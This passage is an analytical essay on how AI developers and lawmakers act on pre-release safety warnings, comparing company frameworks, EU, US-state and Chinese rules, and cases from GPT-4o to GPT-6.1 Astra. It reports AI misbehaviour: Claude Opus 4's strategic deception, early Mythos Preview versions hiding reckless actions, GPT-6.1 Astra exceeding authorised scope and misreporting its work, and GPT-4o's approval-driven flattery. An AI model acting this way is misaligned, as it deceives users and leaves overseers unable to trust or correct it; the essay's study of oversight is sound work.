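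Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, staff choose a "reference class" of comparable models and predict how a new model will perform before they test it. If the model turns out to be more capable than expected, or gains abilities that one of Meta's threat scenarios depends on, they run further evaluations, which amounts to a mandatory review. Good coding scores, for example, normally lead to tests of hacking ability.

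The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign the model a risk threshold, based on how it behaves before safeguards are added. The threshold determines which protections the model needs before Meta will consider deployment. After staff add these protections, reviewers assess the remaining risk, and the same two officers can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The framework is unclear about who can make this decision, since one passage allows either officer to make it and another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

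Meta's employees can report violations anonymously, but all reports eventually reach those two officers and the internal governance team. An employee who thinks one of the officers ignored a warning would therefore be complaining partly to that officer. Protection from retaliation helps, but a direct route to the board would help more. Meta does have a useful rule for small trials. If a model is likely to be more dangerous than earlier ones, Meta must make a preliminary assessment before testing it on a limited share of users. If the risk turns out to be materially higher, Meta must put safeguards in place before the test.

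| Company | Signal that counts | What it sets off | Who recommends | Who decides | What allows an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scores above preset levels, other evidence, or failure to rule an ability out | Safeguards before release at High; a halt in development at Critical until safeguards are specified | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision | A rival's release with weaker safeguards, under stated conditions |
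| Anthropic | Evidence of dangerous ability or inadequate safeguards | A risk assessment and, if Anthropic is well ahead, a delay | Safety staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Rivals close behind |
| Google DeepMind | An alert threshold below the critical level | An assessment and a response plan | Safety staff | Internal councils | Other developers' failure to adopt similar protocols |
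| Meta | Unexpected or threat-related abilities | Further tests, then safeguards that depend on the risk threshold | Director of Alignment and Risk, with reviewers | Chief AI Officer, or in one passage either officer | The officers' judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable |

All four companies require someone to review a serious warning, but none gives the person who raised it a veto. Their frameworks differ most in what happens if the company wants to proceed anyway. OpenAI's has the most detailed conditions, but its chief executive can still reject the recommendation, and that decision stands unless the board reverses it.

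### European law: no release at an unacceptable risk

Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer than the American state laws to making a warning binding. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

Signatories must define risk tiers in advance, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and proceed with development, release or use only if they determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, the company must reduce them before proceeding. This may require withholding the model, restricting access to it, withdrawing it or recalling it. The company must then reassess the risks.

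The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using its own criteria. A high hacking score therefore doesn't directly stop a release, but a company that finds the risk unacceptable can't release the model without breaking the code. The company still has an obvious temptation to find the risk acceptable. To limit this, signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies their decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In many cases they must also use independent outside evaluators.

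The Act itself gives the Commission stronger powers, which it can use from August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the launch goes ahead if the Commission does nothing.

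### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company uses thresholds, assesses catastrophic risks, and considers its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

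California's law makes a company's own promise enforceable but contains no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the document the law requires. Under that framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. If OpenAI found an unacceptable risk in its own assessment and launched the model unchanged, it could face a penalty for breaking its framework.

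OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which contains the halt at Critical and the clause about rivals, is separate from the framework designated under California law. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore not violate the state's requirement to follow the designated framework, although the law also forbids some false and misleading statements about risk. The designated framework covers much smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

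Anthropic has divided its commitments in a similar way. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that the company wrote a framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and suspects companies will submit one version for the law and keep another "for real". A company may have an innocent reason for keeping two documents, such as wanting to experiment with stricter rules without risking a fine each time it changes them, but it could also use the second document to keep its strictest promises where the regulator can't enforce them.

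The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. The law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one fine would be less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue for a year. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might well be a stronger deterrent.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the act much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and requires companies to publish and follow a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

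The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws as transparency measures that Anthropic backed. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that such measures were no longer enough. Anthropic proposed giving a federal agency the power to block or pull dangerous models, and having qualified third parties test models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Disclosure can show the public that a company ignored a warning, but it doesn't let anyone stop the company.

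Independent auditing of AI is still developing. In September OpenAI supported two California bills that would help build a system for it, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors. It also called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. OpenAI may sincerely support these measures and still prefer rules that it helped to write.

### The White House accord and China's coloured warnings

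On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on AI safety. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and a court can't enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor or a committee might make it harder for a company to hide a warning, but if the company ignores them too, the accord provides no legal way to stop the release.

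China has a more explicit system for grading warnings, but it comes from emergency management rather than AI. The national emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents, issued in 2017, grades warnings blue, yellow, orange or red, in order of increasing severity. Officials assess an emerging threat and issue a warning that includes its level, the area likely to be affected, the measures to take and the deadline for taking them. A red warning puts the responsible offices on 24-hour duty and technical teams on standby. Provincial and sector authorities can issue warnings up to orange for their own areas, while the national emergency office handles red ones.

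Much of the response to each colour is set in advance, so officials can spend their time deciding whether the danger is yellow or orange instead of arguing about what an orange warning should mean. An AI company could copy this approach, but the plan itself is for preparing authorities for cyber incidents and doesn't govern whether a company may release a model. Separate rules from 2023 require security assessments and official filings for generative AI services that can influence public opinion. Chinese companies offering those services therefore have obligations to the state before launch that American companies don't.

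### The limits that OpenAI and Amodei proposed in November

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made proposals that went beyond existing company policies. Their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises its two principles: the limits could rise as safety techniques improve, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

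Under the second principle, a developer whose model reached a threshold would have to stop further progress until it showed that its safeguards were good enough. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the main question at the first threshold would be whether people could still reliably monitor the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called a week earlier for shared measures of progress and agreed improvements in monitoring.

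OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ pieces, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If it gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. A better model has a lower number. Perplexity is cheap to calculate and changes smoothly, so it could warn developers that a threshold was approaching.

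Perplexity is a doubtful trigger by itself. Models divide text into pieces differently, and the score depends on the text, so companies would need a common method and a test text that none of them had trained on. Later training can also make a model much better at long tasks, including hacking, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would help, but somebody would still have to decide what to do when the results conflict.

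In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the plan "a high-level idea" and adds that "the details will matter a lot". The missing details include the level of the first threshold, who would judge the safeguards, and what would happen to a company that refused to stop. To explain why it wants common rules, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its best models in September without knowing whether rivals were following similar standards, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

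The second part of Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same day, outlines American legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, describes the first two parts of the proposed legislation in some detail. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test models, and the government could block both commercial release and internal training or use if the risk was unacceptable. The other parts of the proposal are embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor, and safety thresholds for further progress.

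The waiting period is the most automatic part of the plan because it doesn't depend on a warning. Amodei wants every new frontier model to wait 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the period. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with safety research exempt. If a company produced a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8% of the time between models, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up a third to a half.

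| Proposal | What sets it off | What follows | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: waiting period | Completion of a new frontier model | 60–90 days before it may help build a successor | Whether to extend the wait, and which research is exempt |
| Amodei: capability thresholds | A model reaches a threshold without matching safety improvements | No further training or deployment | Whether the improvements are sufficient |
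| Amodei: government testing | A finding of unacceptable risk | The government may block the model | Whether to block it |
| OpenAI: shared limits | A model reaches an agreed threshold | No progress past it without sufficient safeguards | Whether the safeguards are sufficient |

Amodei doesn't want to stop AI development altogether. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him calling that "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, thinks slowing down isn't enough. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", he wrote, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

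Another critic, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from newcomers. That is a danger with licensing, but the June version of Anthropic's proposal would exempt small start-ups. It would cover only developers that use a great deal of computing power and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

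Hot Air accuses Amodei of wanting to hand the industry to auditors with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. thezvi, who supports much of the plan, also asks who would audit the risk reports, and doubts that anyone could write requirements that a determined company couldn't game. They distrust Anthropic for very different reasons, which makes their shared concern about auditors harder to dismiss. A law could address part of this concern by letting the government choose the auditor and by banning financial ties, but fewer people who know how to do the work would then be eligible.

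Delays are also hard to enforce. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training begins. Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences, so the blogger accepts that the schedule probably changed. The 14-day rule is harder to check, because Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. If Congress adopted a 60-day version, an inspector would need to see, on every day of the wait, which models a company was using and for what.

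## What happened when warnings were raised at AI companies

Between April 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to several warnings that later became public. The warnings ranged from a vague feeling to a test score, and the responses ranged from launching the model unchanged to not launching it. In every case, the developer made the final decision about its own model.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

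The testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update were doing "vibe checks", OpenAI's term for having experts talk to each new model before launch. None explicitly reported flattery, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

The testers had no score or stated hypothesis to weigh against the good results from the evaluations and user trial. No rule required OpenAI to act on their unease either, since the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and related problems, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process, which had no test for flattery.

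OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because trial users had responded well. OpenAI writes that "we" made the decision, without naming anyone. The rollout began on a Thursday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure could affect many people.

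The good user trial result, which OpenAI took as a reason to launch, was poor evidence against the testers' concerns. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and OpenAI looks at the same kind of ratings in its trials. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a trial that measures approval, whether it is helpful or just flattering. Suppose 95% of flattering updates and 80% of sound ones would please trial users, and that, given the testers' unease, there was a 30% chance that this update was flattering. The good trial result should then have raised that chance slightly, to 34%.

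OpenAI initially attributed the model's flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It added tests for flattery to the launch process and planned an extra trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback. Someone must now explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, weighing testers' impressions as well as scores. OpenAI also promised to let faults such as deception and unreliability block a launch, a promise that became relevant again with GPT-6.1 Astra.

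### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised against deploying this version "either internally or externally".

Apollo also said that it didn't think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe through scheming, and that all the attempts it described to undermine the developers would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report published with the model, adds that most of the tests included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that none used the kind of instructions an ordinary assistant would get. Some details of the tests were obviously artificial. Anthropic nevertheless called the increase in scheming over its previous model "highly concerning", and its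 own staff had seen much the same behaviour.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't specify how to respond to such warnings. It required tests for dangerous abilities in weapons, hacking and autonomous work, while the broader assessment of the model's conduct was a first pilot. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided which safeguards the model needed. They chose stricter ones than for earlier models only because they couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons, not because of Apollo's findings about deception.

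Anthropic traced much of the problem to the model's readiness to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up. It then found that it had accidentally omitted the only training dataset that dealt with such instructions. Restoring the data wasn't enough, so Anthropic also used several kinds of further training. In one group of tests, early versions almost always agreed to run services that deceived their users, while the final version did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

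The check on the final version did not include Apollo's tests. Anthropic believed the released model would behave roughly like other models in those situations, mainly because it had explored similar scenarios with an automated auditing tool. That is some evidence, but Anthropic both made the fix and chose the scenarios for testing it. Apollo's tests would have shown more directly whether the problem was gone, and their artificial details wouldn't have mattered much in a comparison of the two versions. Anthropic also acknowledged a related fault, which it had begun to correct only very late in training. That fault was still largely present at release, and Anthropic relied on its security to contain it.

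Anthropic followed the advice in a narrow sense, since it didn't release the version Apollo had tested. But no outside tester repeated the tests to confirm the fix. Under a presumption against release, Anthropic would have had to show that the warning no longer applied, and the obvious way was to have Apollo test the model again. A company that pays an evaluator to find problems should also budget for that evaluator to check the final model.

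### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a new model with strong hacking skills. Anterola and colleagues compare the two cases to show why companies need common thresholds. OpenAI had a threshold for hacking, so it classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic had no such threshold, so the more capable Claude Mythos Preview triggered no requirements under its policy. The companies' own documents support most of this account, but Anthropic's response looks considerably stricter in them than the comparison suggests.

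The shared signal was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six, while Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed all ten. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is uncertain, because if they were equally good at the task, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. Mythos Preview's six successes also come from a later evaluation. In April, the UK AI Security Institute had reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

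OpenAI responded by releasing GPT-5.5 with more protection. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes specialist testing for hacking and biology under the Preparedness Framework, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, describes a related model as the first "Instant" model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. That fits Anterola and colleagues' account that OpenAI had already given GPT-5.5 the same rating. The chief executive or a delegate had authority over the final decision, and a High rating didn't forbid a general release.

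While Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview, early signs of unusual ability worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's conduct before allowing wide internal use. Staff got access on 24 February. The model then proved able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected partners that maintain important software, under terms restricting them to cybersecurity work.

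Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anterola and colleagues are right that no threshold for hacking applied. Anthropic had updated the policy five days before the announcement, but it described the two changes to the text as minor, so they are unlikely to have added one.

They slightly overstate their case when they claim that the model activated no protocol. Because Mythos Preview was "significantly more capable" than earlier models, Anthropic's policy required the company to publish a discussion of how the model changed its assessment of risk, though not to restrict access. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a critical post, argues that the company failed to publish this discussion when required.

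Anthropic had no threshold but kept its model from the public, while the company that had one released its model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime harm. To bring that below $1 billion, access controls would have to cut the model's exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. These estimates rest largely on the researchers' own guesses and leave out the help such a model gives to defenders, but they favor Anthropic's more cautious choice of narrow access.

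Partner-only access has its own risks. Anthropic monitored partners' use in three categories, ranging from work that is almost never innocent to work that usually is. It didn't block requests, because defenders need to ask for much the same things as attackers. If someone stole a partner's account, the monitoring might detect it, but the model would still answer the thief's requests.

A shared threshold would have made Anthropic's decision easier to predict, and harder to abandon if a rival had been about to release a similar model. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's rate of complete attacks is above zero. This is meant to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but with the interval they chose, one success in ten attempts is enough, because it gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The rule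 can also miss dangerous models. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all ten. Making more attempts and setting a minimum rate above zero could fix both problems.

The 24-hour review seems to have been too short. An early version of Mythos Preview passed it, but in testing and internal use, early versions occasionally took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic also admits it found oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

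Restricting access gave Anthropic time to prepare a broader release. In June it offered a newer model in two forms. According to the company, Fable 5 was for general use and blocked high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and hacking, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those blocks and went only to a few trusted partners.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI had treated its earlier GPT-5.6 models as High for hacking ability, below the Critical threshold. They could find flaws and produce pieces of attacks, but in tests they couldn't carry out a complete attack on well-protected systems by themselves. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical.

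At that point, the warning was only that a danger had not been ruled out. On 1 September, OpenAI itself rated Astra Critical, which was a positive finding of danger. Its published Preparedness Framework required a halt at that level.

It is harder to tell how much the rule affected what OpenAI did. The pause covered only part of the Astra work, and the company restarted its large training run four days before it announced the Critical rating. OpenAI may have had its safeguards ready by then, in which case the framework didn't require a further halt. The company was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, which would have been a good reason to pause even if Astra had been an ordinary model. Nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the break-in from the effect of the rule.

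When OpenAI released Astra, it reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. That limit is important because, at the Critical level, a model that usually refuses is not enough protection. In OpenAI's test, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the trick requests. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried five would succeed at least once about 36% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and OpenAI could close the attacker's account after the first one.

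The early statement that OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical let the company tighten security and ask for outside tests weeks before it had a firm answer. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have kept developing a Critical model under rules meant for a less dangerous one.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. The model had done poorly at staying within what users had authorised and at telling them accurately what it had done. This case is the closest to the opening situation, in which a model altered files nobody had asked it to touch.

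OpenAI described the failure as narrow. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and giving up too easily when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up than earlier models, but OpenAI didn't let that improvement make up for the other failures. It treated them as a hard block rather than as part of a weighted average. However, the statement included no scores and didn't specify the bar.

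No published rule clearly required OpenAI to hold the model back. The Preparedness Framework deals with catastrophic harm, and OpenAI didn't claim that these faults had crossed one of its thresholds. The nearest rule is OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o episode, to treat deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch. A model that misreports its own work fits that description well. But the promise set no minimum score, so OpenAI could have called the same results acceptable and released the model without clearly breaking the promise. Jain's statement mentions an "extremely high bar" for safety but doesn't mention the promise or any other rule.

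The reports don't name the person who decided to hold the model back. Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the concerns to OpenAI's own researchers. It calls the decision a delay, and the company announced that it would hold the model back, not delete it. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions.

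Several outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but criticised how little the company had explained. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University says that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warns that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying fault in place. OpenAI should therefore check any repaired version on tests that weren't used in the repair. The public account of Claude Opus 4 didn't include such a check.

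Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He adds that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict. If so, a narrow failure in one agent's tests could become a much larger one when hundreds work together, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. But he also says the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to do harm.

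### The cases compared

| Model | Signal and stated strength | Published rule | Who decided | What the company did | What it learned or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Testers' vague unease, against good scores | None for this kind of signal | OpenAI; nobody named | Launched, then withdrew the update within days | Testers' impressions can now block a launch |
| Claude Opus 4 | Outside advice not to deploy an early version | None that made the advice binding | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive set the safeguards | Retrained the model, then released it | Found missing training data; published no rerun of Apollo's tests |
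| GPT-5.5 | Complete simulated attacks, 2 in 10 | High threshold for hacking | Chief executive or delegate, under the framework | Released it with stronger safeguards | The threshold led to safeguards, not a refusal |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Complete simulated attacks, 3 in 10 and later 6 in 10; real flaws found | None for hacking | Anthropic | Gave access only to selected partners | Later split a newer model into a general and a restricted version |
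| GPT-6 Astra | "Cannot rule out" Critical, then a Critical rating | Halt at Critical until safeguards are specified | Chief executive or delegate, under the framework | Paused some work, then released the model with limits | Acting before proof allowed time for tests and security |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Narrowly missed an unpublished bar for scope and honesty | A general promise to treat such faults as blocking | OpenAI; nobody named | Held back the release | Not yet known |

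Whether a threshold existed is a poor guide to how strictly a company responded. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public without a threshold, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of a promise that did not require it to. For GPT-5.5, the threshold led to a release with safeguards, as OpenAI had designed it to. Thresholds may still be valuable, because a company that is cautious voluntarily is free to be less cautious next time.

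GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra both had behavioural faults that no catastrophe threshold covered, but OpenAI released GPT-4o and held Astra. The promise it made between the two decisions may explain the difference. But by September 2026 OpenAI also had more capable models, test results rather than a vague feeling, a break-in to answer for and a lot of public attention. The announcement came the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. With so many differences, nobody can tell which mattered most.

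### The warnings that never become public

These cases aren't a fair sample, because they come from two companies that wrote most of the evidence themselves. The public learned of Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic published it. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had drawn criticism for safety reports that were late or missing. A company that publishes little may look safer than one that describes its problems, because outsiders don't know what to ask about.

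A company that publishes an explanation still decides how much to disclose. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o episode "relatively thin", and Willison (2025) praised the second. Only the second mentioned the testers' unease. If OpenAI had published only the first, the case might now look like a failure of testing rather than a decision to overrule people who had raised a concern.

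Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic removed passages from its published report on the risk that Mythos Preview might misbehave, but arranged for an internal team and some outside reviewers to read them and comment on whether the removals were appropriate. Readers still have to trust the reviewers, but Anthropic isn't the only one judging what it withholds.

The most serious bias is that the public often doesn't hear about warnings that changed nothing. Suppose a company receives 100 warnings. It holds a release after 20 of them and overrides the other 80, and eight of the overrides lead to visible failures. If the public hears only about the holds and the visible failures, it will know of 28 warnings, and the company will seem to have heeded 71% of warnings when it actually heeded 20%. The press can reduce this bias, and The Wall Street Journal was the first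 to report the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. But an ignored memo about a model that seems to work is less likely to make the news than a famous company's cancelled launch.

The public record also rarely shows which warnings were right. Among these cases, it does so clearly only for GPT-4o, because OpenAI released the same model that had worried the testers and millions of people then used it. Anthropic changed Claude Opus 4 after Apollo's warning, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so neither company found out what the original model would have done in public. If warnings are correct 30% of the time, as in the earlier worked example, seven in ten models that a company holds back because of a warning would have been sound, but outsiders could not tell which ones.

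A company can recover some of this information if it keeps the rejected version and continues testing it. OpenAI could measure how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its instructions on realistic tasks in a sealed system, and publish the rate beside that of the version it releases. This would help the company judge whether its standard for release was right, though it wouldn't reproduce what millions of users would have asked of the model.
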